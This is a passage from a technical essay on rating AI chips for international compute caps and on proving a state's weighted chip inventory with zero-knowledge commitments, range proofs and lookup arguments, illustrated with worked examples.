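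ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of models but Huaweiopolis cannot, however many weak chips it adds. Huaweiopolis's old chips gain nothing from 4-bit formats, their memory is too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy, and a training run across so many of them would spend most of its time on communication. In extreme cases, the training might fail.

This is a thought experiment without measurements. Its argument about memory fits the Ascend 910C but not the H20, whose bandwidth exceeds the H100's. If all 6.5 million weak chips were H20s, Huaweiopolis would have far more memory bandwidth than Nvidiana and could serve existing models to a great many users. Its weakness would be in training, where the argument about links is stronger. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei plans to connect far more chips into a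 single high-speed system, which may weaken that argument over time.

Part of Nvidiana's advantage comes from concentrating its best chips in a few places. A per-chip rating can't capture this, because a chip has the same rating wherever it is, so addressing it requires a limit on the largest cluster. But even if both sides had identical buildings and cables, a cap in H100-equivalents would leave Nvidiana ahead in training. A rating based on operations alone therefore tends to favour the party with the better chips, at least when the concern is training new models.

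### A rating for inference

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) called processing speed a strong proxy for inference capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes replacing it with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips. The index, published in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while AI agents work through long tasks. In the modelled workload, each request has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of context already in memory, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. Holding and rereading so much context takes a lot of memory, so the result depends on memory size, bandwidth, links between chips and low-precision formats as well as processing speed.

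A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one GB300 is worth eight H200s on the index, against about 2.5 by 8-bit operations. It also reports that by mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the world's inference capacity but only 50 percent of its peak operations. Blackwell chips thus provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak operations as other chips. The choice of unit also changes the measured growth in capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that capacity grew 4.6 times on the index and 2.6 times in 8-bit operations between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

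For these Nvidia chips, the index widens the gaps without changing the order. The H200 still ranks below the GB300, and the GB300 below the newer Vera Rubin. The order is more likely to change among chips with an unusual balance of memory and speed. An H20 would probably do much better on the index than on TPP.

One weakness of the index as a basis for a treaty is that it ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch tested the GB300 with the language model Kimi K3, the chip reached about half its calculated throughput. This shortfall affects the ratings only if older chips come closer to their calculated throughput. If an H200 reached its full calculated throughput, the GB300 would be worth four H200s instead of eight.

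The other weakness is that results depend heavily on the workload and the unit. In Epoch's model, one Vera Rubin chip is worth about 2.2 GB300s. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems have up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, based on Nvidia's own measurements with agents that write software. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. But a state that owned many GB300s and feared its rival's Vera Rubins would have a reason to argue for the larger figure.

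Conversion ratios can also distort a proof about shares. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how much of their computing capacity goes to making models more capable and how much to other uses, such as serving customers. Each company would log its GPU-hours by chip type and convert them into a single unit, for example H100-equivalents. It would publish the ratios with each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

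Suppose a company uses 20,000 H200s for research on capabilities and 10,000 GB300s to serve customers. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H200s, research makes up 44 percent of the weighted total. If it counts as eight, research makes up 20 percent, even though the chips are allocated the same way. Publishing the ratios lets outsiders see what the company chose, but they can correct for it only if they also know how many hours each type of chip ran. It would be safer to require all companies to use the same ratios.

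### How an official formula aged

The United States has already had to abandon one formula for rating computers, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which its export controls used for more than a decade. CTP was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed in December 2005 to replace it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put the change into US law the following April.

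CTP gave credit for operations on short numbers. At first few cheap processors were good at these, but by the early 2000s ordinary PC processors had special instructions for them, to play video and sound. As a result, the formula overstated the scientific capability of such machines by up to a factor of two. It also treated clusters of cheap processors much like "vector" supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. US officials considered the vector machines more important for national security.

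The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and weights them by type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × (64-bit speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (64-bit speed of all others)

The main control threshold was a weighted speed of 0.75 trillion operations per second, which a vector machine reached at an unweighted speed of about 0.83 trillion and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the weight of 0.3 for non-vector machines a rough approximation of how the two classes compared over a range of applications. The weight was also a political judgment, because the United States wanted to stop controlling machines that China could already build from ordinary parts.

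APP would be useless for AI chips. Nvidia lists about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100 but little more than 1 trillion for the GB300, because AI models do not need 64-bit precision. By this measure, an H100 would count for about fifty GB300s. Operations on short numbers, which inflated a rating in 2006, are now what AI developers buy chips for. TPP counts these operations, but it could become outdated in the same way if manufacturers put most of their effort into memory and links.

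The Bureau of Industry and Security also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected the alternatives because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. This objection has weakened for memory, since AI chipmakers now advertise its size and bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth is still hard to define because it depends on how an operator connects the chips as well as on the chips themselves.

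### Breaking a limit without adding a chip

In the three-site example, the parties rated type C at 36,000, which fits a chip that performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Suppose the same chip performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, as a GB300 does, and the parties later decide to count these. Type C's rating then rises to 60,000, and each of the state's 7,000 type-C chips adds another 24,000 to the state's total.

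| | Old rating | New rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 260 million | 260 million | 700 million |
| Site 2 | 660 million | 780 million | 700 million |
| Site 3 | 122 million | 170 million | 700 million |
| All sites | 1,042 million | 1,210 million | 1,200 million |

The state now breaks both the cap and the site limit, though it hasn't added a chip. To comply again, it would have to remove 1,334 type-C chips from Site 2. It could move most of them to Site 1, but would have to retire at least 167 to get back under the cap.

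The parties could adjust the limits at the same time. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security converted some of its thresholds by finding a processor whose old rating matched the old threshold, calculating its new rating and rounding up. The Intel 386 was the reference for the lowest threshold. In the example, the result would depend on the reference chip. If the parties choose type C, every limit rises by two thirds, the cap becomes 2,000 million, and the state complies, but a rival that owns only type B could expand from 75,000 chips to 125,000. If they choose type B, the limits stay the same and the state is in breach. The party with the newest chips will prefer type C as the reference.

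The parties could instead let chips they already own keep their old rating. This avoids a sudden breach but makes two identical chips count differently depending on when their owner bought them, so the prover would have to commit to purchase dates too. Freezing the rating of every listed type for a fixed term, say three years, and then renegotiating ratings and limits together would probably work better.

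Frequent re-rating would also reveal more about the state's inventory. If the state proved compliance under the old table but could not under the new one, its rival would learn that the state owned a substantial number of type-C chips. Even if both proofs succeeded, the rival would have two bounds on the same hidden counts.

### One rating, the highest of several, or separate caps

Negotiators who want to take account of memory can keep a single rating based on operations and accept its errors, give each chip the highest of several ratings, or set separate caps on operations and memory. To compare these options, take a cap equal to 100,000 H100s, about the capacity of a typical AI data centre according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. If memory counts, let it count by bandwidth relative to the H100. The table shows how many chips a party could own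 if all of them were of one type:

| Chip | Operations only (TPP) | Higher of operations and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 317,000 | 168,000 |
| H20 | 669,000 | 84,000 |
| H200 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 124,000 | 105,000 |
| GB300 | 26,400 | 26,400 |

Rating chips only by operations is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it favors chips like the H20. A party could build enormous inference capacity under a cap based on this rating, and manufacturers would have a reason to design chips for that purpose.

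Taking the higher rating closes this gap. It favours the party with the newest chips, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth and the GB300's allowance doesn't change. Owners of older chips and of H20s lose the most. This method also overstates a mixed stock, because it rates each chip on its best feature and then adds up ratings based on different features. A party with 40,000 H20s and 13,000 GB300s would count as having 97,000 H100s, just under the cap, but its chips would match only about 55,000 H100s in operations and about 79,000 in memory bandwidth.

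With separate caps on operations and bandwidth, each at the level of 100,000 H100s, the same party would have room to grow under both. For a stock of a single type, separate caps allow the same number of chips as the higher rating does. They are fairer to a party with a mixed stock, and the verifier learns more because each proof bounds a quantity that is meaningful by itself. The circuit needs only a second column of ratings and a second sum. But negotiators would have to agree on two numbers instead of one, and a party could still exchange capacity it does not need for capacity it does.

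The January 2026 US rule on exports to China already limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, though per chip rather than in total. According to ChinaTalk, US congressman John Moolenaar proposed capping China's aggregate AI computing power, including memory and network bandwidth, at 10 percent of US capacity. His later bill, the SCALE Act, dropped the aggregate cap and would allow exports of chips up to 110 percent as powerful as the best that China can make at scale. A per-chip limit is easier to observe but doesn't limit how many chips a country accumulates.

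### New, modified and unlisted chips

A rating table has to cover more than the well-known chip types. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists over 180 accelerators, and manufacturers keep adding variants. The agreement also has to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia sells the GB300 in units that combine a conventional processor with two GPUs, so a party that counted each unit as one chip would declare only half its capacity.

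The simplest rule for an unlisted chip is to assign it the highest rating in the table until the parties agree on a lower one. An owner of weak unlisted chips then has a reason to submit them for testing, and an owner of secret, powerful ones gains little by keeping them off the list. The rule undercounts a chip that is more powerful than every listed one. One remedy is to estimate a ceiling on the chip's rating from its area, which an inspector can measure. If the best listed type reached 40 TPP per square millimetre, an unlisted chip of 600 square millimetres would count for 24,000 TPP. The parties would have to raise the density figure as manufacturing improved.

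A chip never runs faster than its theoretical peak and usually runs slower, so tests can show that its rating is too low but not what the rating should be. Measured speed also changes with software. In the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark series, AMD's training results improved by about 20 percent on unchanged hardware and Nvidia's by 20 to 85 percent, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. A rating based on such results would rise every few months even if the chip stayed the same. The theoretical peak is steadier, so the parties could take it from the manufacturer's documents and use tests to catch ratings that are too low.

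Chips with unusual designs are harder to place in any table. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chips from Groq and Cerebras keep their memory on the chip, so a measure based on the bandwidth of separate memory would miss their main strength. It adds that some architectures do more work per operation than a GPU. The parties would have to rate such chips individually, perhaps by comparing them with listed types on several agreed tasks and taking the highest result.

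A modified chip's rating should depend on whether its owner can reverse the modification. If a manufacturer permanently disables part of a chip, it is fair to give the chip a lower rating. If only software restricts the chip, it should keep the rating of the unrestricted version, because its owner could remove the restriction after the inspection. Adding memory to a chip would change its rating only if memory counts toward the rating.

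## Proving a weighted total

Once the parties have agreed on the ratings and the cap, the state with three sites has to show that its 30,000 type-A, 40,000 type-B and 7,000 type-C chips have a weighted total of at most 1,200 million. It can calculate directly with Pedersen commitments, which takes little computing power, or write the whole claim as a circuit, which is more flexible. The constructions below apply these standard techniques to the running example.

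### Calculating with hidden counts

The state publishes one commitment for each chip type, using the public numbers *g* and *h* and three secret random numbers:

*K*(A) = *g*^30,000 × *h*^*r*(A)

*K*(B) = *g*^40,000 × *h*^*r*(B)

*K*(C) = *g*^7,000 × *h*^*r*(C)

Anyone can raise each commitment to the power of that type's rating. For type A, *K*(A)^5,000 equals *g*^150,000,000 × *h*^(5,000 × *r*(A)), which is a commitment to 150 million, the type's contribution to the weighted total. Multiplying the three results gives

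*K* = *g*^1,042,000,000 × *h*^*R*, where *R* = 5,000 × *r*(A) + 16,000 × *r*(B) + 36,000 × *r*(C).

The verifier can do this alone and ends up with a commitment to the total, but doesn't learn the total. It then divides *g*^1,200,000,000 by *K*:

*D* = *g*^158,000,000 × *h*^(−*R*)

*D* is a commitment to the room left under the cap. Only the state knows the 158 million and *R*, so only the state can prove anything about them.

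Public ratings make the weighted total easier to prove because the state does not have to prove that it multiplied each count by its rating correctly. The verifier can raise a commitment to the power 36,000 with 19 multiplications. If the ratings were also hidden, the state would have to prove, for every type, that a third hidden number is the product of the hidden count and the hidden rating.

Several earlier works also subtract values inside commitments. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a working system in which one AI agent proves to another that a client's order is within a limit. The verifier derives a commitment to the limit minus the order, as above. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) does the same with time stamps. Dividing two consecutive commitments gives a commitment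 to the time between the two stamps, and the writer of a text proves that this time is long enough.

To hide which types it owns, the state should publish a commitment for every type in the rating table, including types it doesn't own, since a commitment to zero looks like any other. The state also has to choose new random numbers for each declaration. If it bought 500 type-C chips and kept the old *r*(C), dividing the new commitment by the old one would leave *g*^500, and the verifier could find 500 by trying numbers in turn.

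The commitments are binding only if nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. In the toy version with the prime 23, 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3, so *h* is the eighth power of *g*, and a prover who knows this can open any commitment to any count. The parties can avoid this problem by deriving *h* from the hash of an agreed phrase, so that neither side can choose *h*.

### Proving that the difference is not negative

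The division also works for the state with 77,000 type-C chips, which is far above the cap, so the prover has to add a range proof for the hidden difference. The 31 binary digits from the first section cover every difference that can occur under a cap of 1,200 million. The honest state's difference of 158 million would fit into 28 digits, but the verifier would learn from a 28-digit proof that the total is above 931 million.

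*SoK: Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024) describes Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, as the most widely used range proof. It works most conveniently with 32 or 64 binary digits. For a 32-digit number, the prover commits to all the digits at once. Random challenges then combine the conditions on the digits (each is 0 or 1, and together they make up the hidden number) into a single equation involving two lists of 32 numbers. Instead of sending the lists, the prover folds them in half five times, until each contains one number, and sends two values per fold. The proof also includes nine other values, for a total of 19 values of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes. A 64-digit range needs one more fold and takes 672 bytes.

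Christ and colleagues compiled these figures for a 32-digit range:

| Method | Proof size (bytes) | Proving time (milliseconds) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 610 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Sharp | 335 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Groth16, a general circuit system | 192 | 34 | 4 |
| ALS, based on lattices | 5,900 | not given | not given |

The Sharp times come from a laptop and the others from a server, so small differences between them mean little. Gopalakrishna measured almost the same times for Bulletproofs on a single rented processor, 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 milliseconds to check.

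One proof can cover several ranges. Gopalakrishna proved sixteen 64-digit ranges in 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs, and generated the proof in about 173 milliseconds. By the same size formula, the state's three counts and the difference would need 736 bytes. A rating table with 180 types would need 1,120 bytes for the proof and 5,760 for the commitments. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of digits, generating that proof would take about 1.4 seconds.

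Sharp looks better than Bulletproofs in the table, but Christ and colleagues note that its soundness guarantee is weaker and that it would need additional proof elements to protect hidden payments. The same caution probably applies to a weighted total, because both rely on sums of committed numbers. *VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025) proposes a newer range proof designed to be quick to check. Like Bulletproofs, it doesn't need a trusted setup, a preparatory step that generates a secret. Anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs.

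Quantum computers are a larger concern than a few milliseconds of computing time for an agreement meant to last decades. A quantum computer would let a prover forge range proofs of the Bulletproofs kind, although old Pedersen commitments would still hide their counts. Lattice-based methods should also resist forgery by a quantum computer. Their proofs are long, which is a serious drawback on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte, but hardly matters for a declaration that a state makes twice a year. The greater difficulty is that many lattice commitments are valid only for small numbers. They can be added only to a limited extent, and multiplying one by a rating of 36,000 may not give a valid commitment at all.

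### The same claim as a circuit

In the second method, the three counts are private inputs to a circuit like the one in the first section. The arithmetic and range checks take 95 constraints, and recomputing the commitments takes many more.

In the survey's measurements, Groth16 takes about five times as long as Bulletproofs to prove the same range. The difference is only 28 milliseconds, so computing time is no reason to avoid a circuit for a claim this small. The main drawbacks are that Groth16 needs a trusted setup, which two rivals would have to run jointly, and that a circuit gives its designers more chances to make mistakes. Bulletproofs can also prove general circuits. It needs no trusted setup and can take Pedersen commitments directly as inputs, but the time to check such a proof grows with the size of the circuit.

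A circuit is worth using despite these drawbacks when the inventory consists of batches whose type is hidden. With commitments alone, the state would have to publish one commitment per listed type for every batch, and nearly all of them would be commitments to zero. A circuit can multiply a hidden count by a hidden rating in a single constraint, if a lookup argument proves that the rating comes from the agreed table.

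It is also the better choice when conditions depend on one another. Suppose the cap falls from 1,200 to 1,100 million for any party with more than 5,000 type-C chips. The prover supplies a hidden digit *d*, which is 1 if the lower cap applies, and the circuit uses 1,200 million − 100 million × *d* as the cap. To stop the prover from choosing *d* freely, the circuit requires

*d* × (*n* − 5,001) + (1 − *d*) × (5,000 − *n*)

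to pass a range check, where *n* is the number of type-C chips. For the state's 7,000 chips, this comes to 1,999 if *d* is 1 and to −2,000 if *d* is 0, so only *d* = 1 passes. The state then has 58 million left under the lower cap, and the verifier doesn't learn which of the two caps applied.

A third reason to use a circuit is that it can open the commitments once and check every limit on the same figures, which helps if the agreement limits operations, memory bandwidth and individual sites. For a single cap with public ratings, the first method is simpler and should be the default.

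### How a false total could pass

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024) examines 141 security flaws in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short zero-knowledge proofs that includes Groth16. Most were reported in security audits, and 99 were in circuits. In 95 of those 99, the circuit had too few constraints, and in 25 the missing constraint concerned an input. Adding range checks is one of the main remedies the study recommends. The first method has almost no circuit, which leaves little room for circuit flaws, but it needs the same range checks.

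A proof that checked only the difference would accept negative counts. Suppose the state expands from 40,000 to 60,000 type-B chips, which brings its total to 1,362 million. It declares all its chips truthfully but adds a record of "minus 7,000" type-C chips. The extra record cuts the total by 252 million to 1,110 million, below the cap. Inspectors who looked up real chips in the declaration would find all of them, so this cheat is harder to detect than leaving chips out.

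Cryptocurrencies with hidden amounts face the same attack. As Christ and colleagues explain, a sender who could commit to a negative payment could create coins out of nothing. A separate range proof for every committed number prevents the attack in both cases. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes this method for a hidden table of numbers. The prover commits to each entry separately, proves with Bulletproofs that none is negative, and adds a proof that the separate commitments match the commitment to the whole table. A prover whose inventory is in a Merkle tree can skip this last step by using the Pedersen commitments as the leaves.

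Even with positive counts, a weighted total can wrap around. In the toy group, exponents start again at 11, so a total of 11 is treated as 0. Suppose the commitment 4 holds a count of 3 for a chip type rated 2, and the commitment 12 holds a count of 5 for a type rated 1. The weighted total is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. The verifier computes 4^2 × 12 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Because 8 is also a commitment to zero, the verifier cannot distinguish a total of 11 from no chips.

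Real groups are far larger, but some general proof systems use small primes for speed. One popular choice is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The state with 77,000 type-C chips has a total of 2,772 million, and all its counts and ratings are ordinary numbers. In a circuit that works modulo this prime, that total becomes about 625 million, which is under the cap.

To rule this out, the designers calculate the largest total that the range checks allow:

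- Every count has at most 20 binary digits, so it is below 2^20.
- Every rating is below 2^16, so a count times a rating is below 2^36.
- With at most 256 types, or 2^8, the total is below 2^44, about 17.6 trillion.

A total above the cap produces a negative difference, which appears as a number between *p* − 2^44 and *p*. The range proof accepts only numbers below 2^31, so the two ranges cannot overlap if *p* is larger than 2^44 + 2^31. In the group that Bulletproofs commonly uses, *p* is about 2^252, which is far larger than necessary. Giving every count 32 binary digits instead of 20 would raise the largest total to 2^56, and the ranges still would not overlap. A system with a prime of 31 binary digits would have to split each total into smaller pieces and handle the carrying explicitly. The designers have to repeat the calculation if the agreement later adds types, raises ratings or splits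 the inventory into more records.

Ready-made components can reintroduce this problem. Circom, a common language for writing circuits, has a component called LessThan that compares two numbers of a given length. It does not check that both inputs fit that length, and its answer is unreliable if they do not. If a designer used LessThan to enforce the cap without range-checking the counts, a total of "minus 252 million" would pass as less than 1,200 million. *zkFuzz* (2025), which presents a tool that finds circuit errors automatically, includes examples of circuits that have too few constraints because their designers used LessThan insecurely.

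The ratings and the cap must also come from the agreement, not the prover. If the designers made the cap a private input, the prover could choose any cap and give a valid proof for it. In Gopalakrishna's system, a separate team digitally signs each limit, and the verification software checks the signature every time it uses the limit. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register a limit of 2^31 and comply with it.

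### Ratings with decimals

Circuits and commitments work only with whole numbers. If an agreement counts in H100-equivalents, the parties have to multiply all ratings and the cap by a common factor and round the results. Measured by TPP, an A100 is worth 0.31515 of an H100. With a factor of 100, its rating becomes 32 if the parties round up and 31 if they round down. For 100,000 A100s, the true total is 31,515 H100-equivalents, but the proof would use 32,000 or 31,000.

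If weights are rounded up, no party above the true limit can pass, but a party just below it may fail. Rounding down has the opposite effect. For a cap, rounding up is safer, and a larger factor keeps the error small. Rounding adds at most one unit to each chip's weight, so with a factor of 100, the total for 77,000 chips could be too high by up to 770 H100-equivalents. With a factor of 10,000, the error would be less than eight, and the range proof would have to cover only seven more binary digits.

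Limits on a ratio are harder to handle, because a higher rating on the permitted side, here domestic chips, loosens the limit. The easier approach is to treat the rounded numbers as the official ratings and use them for both exported and domestic chips. Rounding exported chips' ratings up and domestic chips' ratings down would be more cautious, but an exporter that sells a single type of chip and stands at exactly 50 percent would then fail.

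### Ratios

Division works differently in modular arithmetic than it does with ordinary numbers. In the toy group, half of 5 is 8, because 2 × 8 = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 11. A circuit that divided domestic shipments by two could therefore produce a limit that is far too high, and cross-multiplication avoids this.

The 50 percent test for exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), can serve as an example. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that Nvidia has sold two million H200s. If 85 percent went to US customers, that makes 1.7 million, and up to 850,000 could go to China. Suppose the exporter has committed to 1,700,000 domestic chips in *K*(US) and to 800,000 exports in *K*(China). The verifier computes

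*K*(US) ÷ *K*(China)^2 = *g*^100,000 × *h*^(*r*(US) − 2 × *r*(China))

and the exporter proves that the hidden difference, 100,000, is not negative. The verifier learns neither figure. With several chip types that count together by TPP, the verifier first raises each commitment to its rating, as for a cap. If every type has to pass separately, the exporter gives one range proof per type.

The range has to be long enough for any honest exporter to use. At 15,840 TPP per chip, domestic shipments come to about 26.9 billion TPP, which needs 35 binary digits. A 32-digit range ends at about 4.3 billion, so an exporter that had sent fewer than about 714,000 chips to China would be too far below the limit to prove its compliance. A 64-digit range solves this and adds 64 bytes to the proof.

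A seller can evade a cap by leaving out chips, but under a ratio it can also cheat by inventing domestic shipments. No range proof can detect an invented sale. A commitment from the buyer would be better evidence that the sale took place.

### Figures from two parties

Suppose a distributor handles the US sales and commits to the 1.7 million chips, while the exporter commits to its own 800,000. If both use the same *g* and *h*, the verifier can combine the commitments as before. The companies must also use the same ratings and closing date. But to produce the range proof, the prover needs the difference and the combined random number, and each company knows only its own chip count and random number.

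The distributor could send its count and random number privately to the exporter, which then makes the proof alone. The distributor signs its commitment so that the exporter cannot replace it. The verifier still learns neither company's count, but the exporter learns the distributor's sales. Business partners may accept this, or they may give both companies' counts and random numbers to an auditor instead.

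Rival states would not share their secret figures. If an agreement limited one state to half the capacity of another, they could agree on a public number, and the first would prove that its capacity is at most that number while the second proved that its capacity is at least twice that number. In the export example, the exporter would prove that it shipped at most 825,000 chips, and the distributor that it sold at least 1,650,000. Each party needs only its own secrets, and the two proofs together imply the ratio. The drawback is that the verifier learns a bound on each figure, and the parties have to find a suitable number without revealing more than that.

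Secure multi-party computation avoids the public number. The two sides exchange encrypted or randomly split data and jointly calculate the digits of the difference and the proof, without either learning the other's figure. This takes much more work than an ordinary range proof. The "multi-prover aggregation" that Christ and colleagues discuss is simpler, but it is not a substitute because it merges several parties' separate range proofs into one without proving anything about the difference between their figures.

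The party that publishes second could also copy the other's commitment and so claim an equal figure without knowing it. Each party should therefore use the short protocol from the first section to prove that it knows the contents of its own commitment. The hash that replaces the verifier's challenge should cover the party's name, the date and the exact limit, so that nobody can reuse the proof. Gopalakrishna's proofs include the identities of both agents, the version of the limit and a number that the verifier issues for each request. In tests, replaying an old proof under a new request failed.

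## How the agreed table of ratings enters the proof

A weighted total depends on both the ratings and the counts, so the verifier needs to know that the proof used the agreed table. The designers can write the ratings into the circuit as constants, pass them in as public inputs, or commit to the table and let the prover look ratings up in it. Their choice affects how much work it takes to revise the table and how easily the prover can hide the type of chip in each batch.

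### Constants, public inputs or a committed table

The simplest option is to write the ratings into the circuit as constants, as in the constraint 5,000*a* + 16,000*b* + 36,000*c* = *w*. The prover then can't replace them, and multiplying by a constant adds no constraint. The drawback is that changing a rating changes the circuit. If the parties raise type C to 60,000, they need a new verification key, the short file derived from the circuit that the verifier uses to check proofs. With Groth16, they also have to repeat the trusted setup. PLONK, another general proof system, avoids this because one setup serves many circuits, and each side can derive the new key alone.

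If the ratings are public inputs, the circuit and the key stay the same when the ratings change, and the verifier just enters the new numbers. The circuit multiplies two variables for each type, which adds 180 constraints for a table of 180 types. Checking also takes longer because Groth16 needs one extra exponentiation for every public input, although the proof stays the same size, according to *Bionetta* (2025), a system for proving the results of machine-learning models. The extra checking time hardly matters for 180 ratings. It is more important that the verifier enters the ratings from its own copy of the agreement and not from the prover's file.

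Both options suit an inventory with one count per chip type. A list of batches with hidden types needs an extra step, because the circuit must look up the right rating for each row. Each row could include 180 hidden bits, with a single 1 marking the rating to use. A thousand batches would then take about 180,000 constraints, fewer than a single Merkle proof with the American standard hash. But an agreement that tracks individual chips would need 77,000 rows for the state in the example, and about 13.9 million constraints just to select ratings.

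A lookup argument is another way to check each row's rating against the agreed table, and it takes a few operations per row. The parties commit to the table once, and the prover shows that every row's (type, rating) pair appears in it, without revealing where. *SoK: Lookup Table Arguments* (Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a lookup may add more work than it saves when only a small part of the hidden data needs one. Selecting ratings with binary digits is therefore good enough for a few hundred batches.

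A committed table isn't always easy to replace. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves the outputs of language models, fills its lookup tables once, at setup. A rating table built this way would be as fixed as constants. Designers can make revisions easy by keeping the table's commitment outside the verification key and letting the verifier supply it.

### A lookup in the three-type table

*plookup* (Gabizon and Williamson, 2020) introduced the first widely used lookup argument, in which the prover merges the table and the looked-up entries into one sorted list. *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives* (Haböck, 2023) replaced the sorted list with a tally of how many times each table entry is looked up. This method, called LogUp, turns every entry into a fraction, 1 ÷ (*x* − entry), where *x* is a random number. If every looked-up entry is in the table, the fractions of the looked-up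 entries add up to the same sum as the table's fractions, each multiplied by its tally. Otherwise, the two sums differ for almost every *x*.

The state with three sites has six batches: 20,000 type A and 10,000 type B at Site 1, 30,000 type B and 5,000 type C at Site 2, and 10,000 type A and 2,000 type C at Site 3. We can do the calculation on paper by numbering the types 1, 2 and 3, writing the ratings in thousands, and working modulo 101.

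1. The parties commit to the table. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving how a developer fine-tuned a language model, uses no random number for this commitment, because a public table needs no hiding. Anyone can therefore recompute it and get the same value.
2. The prover commits to the type, rating and count of each row, and to the tallies, which are 2 for each type. These commitments do use random numbers.
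3. The verifier sends two random numbers, say 10 and *x* = 70. The first one folds each pair into a single number, the rating plus 10 times the type.
4. The prover commits to the fraction for every row and every table entry, and proves that each fraction times its denominator is 1.
5. The prover shows that the two sums are equal.

Type B folds to 16 + 20 = 36. Its denominator is 70 − 36 = 34, and its fraction is 3, because 34 × 3 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1. The other fractions follow in the same way:

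| Pair | Folded value | Denominator | Fraction modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, rating 5 | 15 | 55 | 90 |
| Type B, rating 16 | 36 | 34 | 3 |
| Type C, rating 36 | 66 | 4 | 76 |
| Type C, rating 5 (false) | 35 | 35 | 26 |

The six rows add up to 90 + 3 + 3 + 76 + 90 + 76 = 338, which leaves 35. The table side is 2 × 90 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 76, which is also 338.

Suppose the state gives the 5,000 type-C chips at Site 2 type A's rating, which would cut its total by 155 million. The rows then add up to 288, which leaves a remainder of 86. With tallies of 2, 2 and 1, the table side leaves a remainder of 60, so the proof fails.

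The prover has to commit to the rows and the tallies before it learns *x* or the folding number. If it knew in advance that *x* would be 70, it could enter a tally of 78 for type B, and the table side would also leave 86. If it knew the folding number, it could give type C a rating of 6, because 6 + 30 is 36, the folded value of type B.

For fixed tallies, the chance that a false row passes is at most the number of rows plus the number of table entries, divided by the size of the number system. In the toy example, this limit is 9 in 101. With 77,000 rows, 180 types and a prime of about 2^252, it is about 1 in 10^71. Folding adds a similarly tiny risk. With a prime of 31 binary digits, the limit would be about 1 in 28,000, which is too high for a treaty, so systems with small primes draw *x* from a larger number system.

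A false row can also pass if the prover repeats it often enough. In the toy example, 101 copies of the false pair would add 101 × 26, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 101. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of large language models, has to prevent this because one of its proofs makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime. It splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, each with its own tallies. An inventory with 77,000 rows is far too short for this attack, even with a 31-bit prime.

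After the lookup, the circuit multiplies each row's count by its rating, adds the results and compares the total with the cap as before. The state can also hide how many batches it has by padding its list of rows. *VRMaaS* (2026), which proves the scores that one language model gives another's answers, pads its list of lookups with copies of a table entry. The state could similarly add rows of type A with a count of zero, which raise the tally but not the weighted total.

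The same lookup method can replace some of the binary digits in range proofs. *Certified but Private* (2026), which proves guarantees about neural networks, checks ranges by looking numbers up in a table of all permitted values. A chip count of 20 binary digits would need two lookups in a table of the numbers from 0 to 1,023, one for each half of its digits. Using lookups this way is worthwhile only for long inventories.

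### Which lookup argument to use

A rating table with 180 chip types is tiny by the standards of this field, so LogUp or plookup is enough. Lasso is designed for enormous tables with a regular structure. The cq method handles large irregular tables quickly, but Hafezi and colleagues point out that it needs a long preparation, which conventional schemes have to repeat after any change to the table. Haböck estimates that plookup takes about 1.5 times as many multiplications as LogUp when one column of data uses the table, and about four times as many with 20 columns. An inventory needs only one folded column, so the difference is small.

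For small tables, Soukhanov (2025), in *Logup*, describes an improvement in which the prover commits to the position of each entry but not to the entry itself. The saving is large when the table contains very long numbers, but ratings have at most 16 binary digits, so an inventory proof would gain little.

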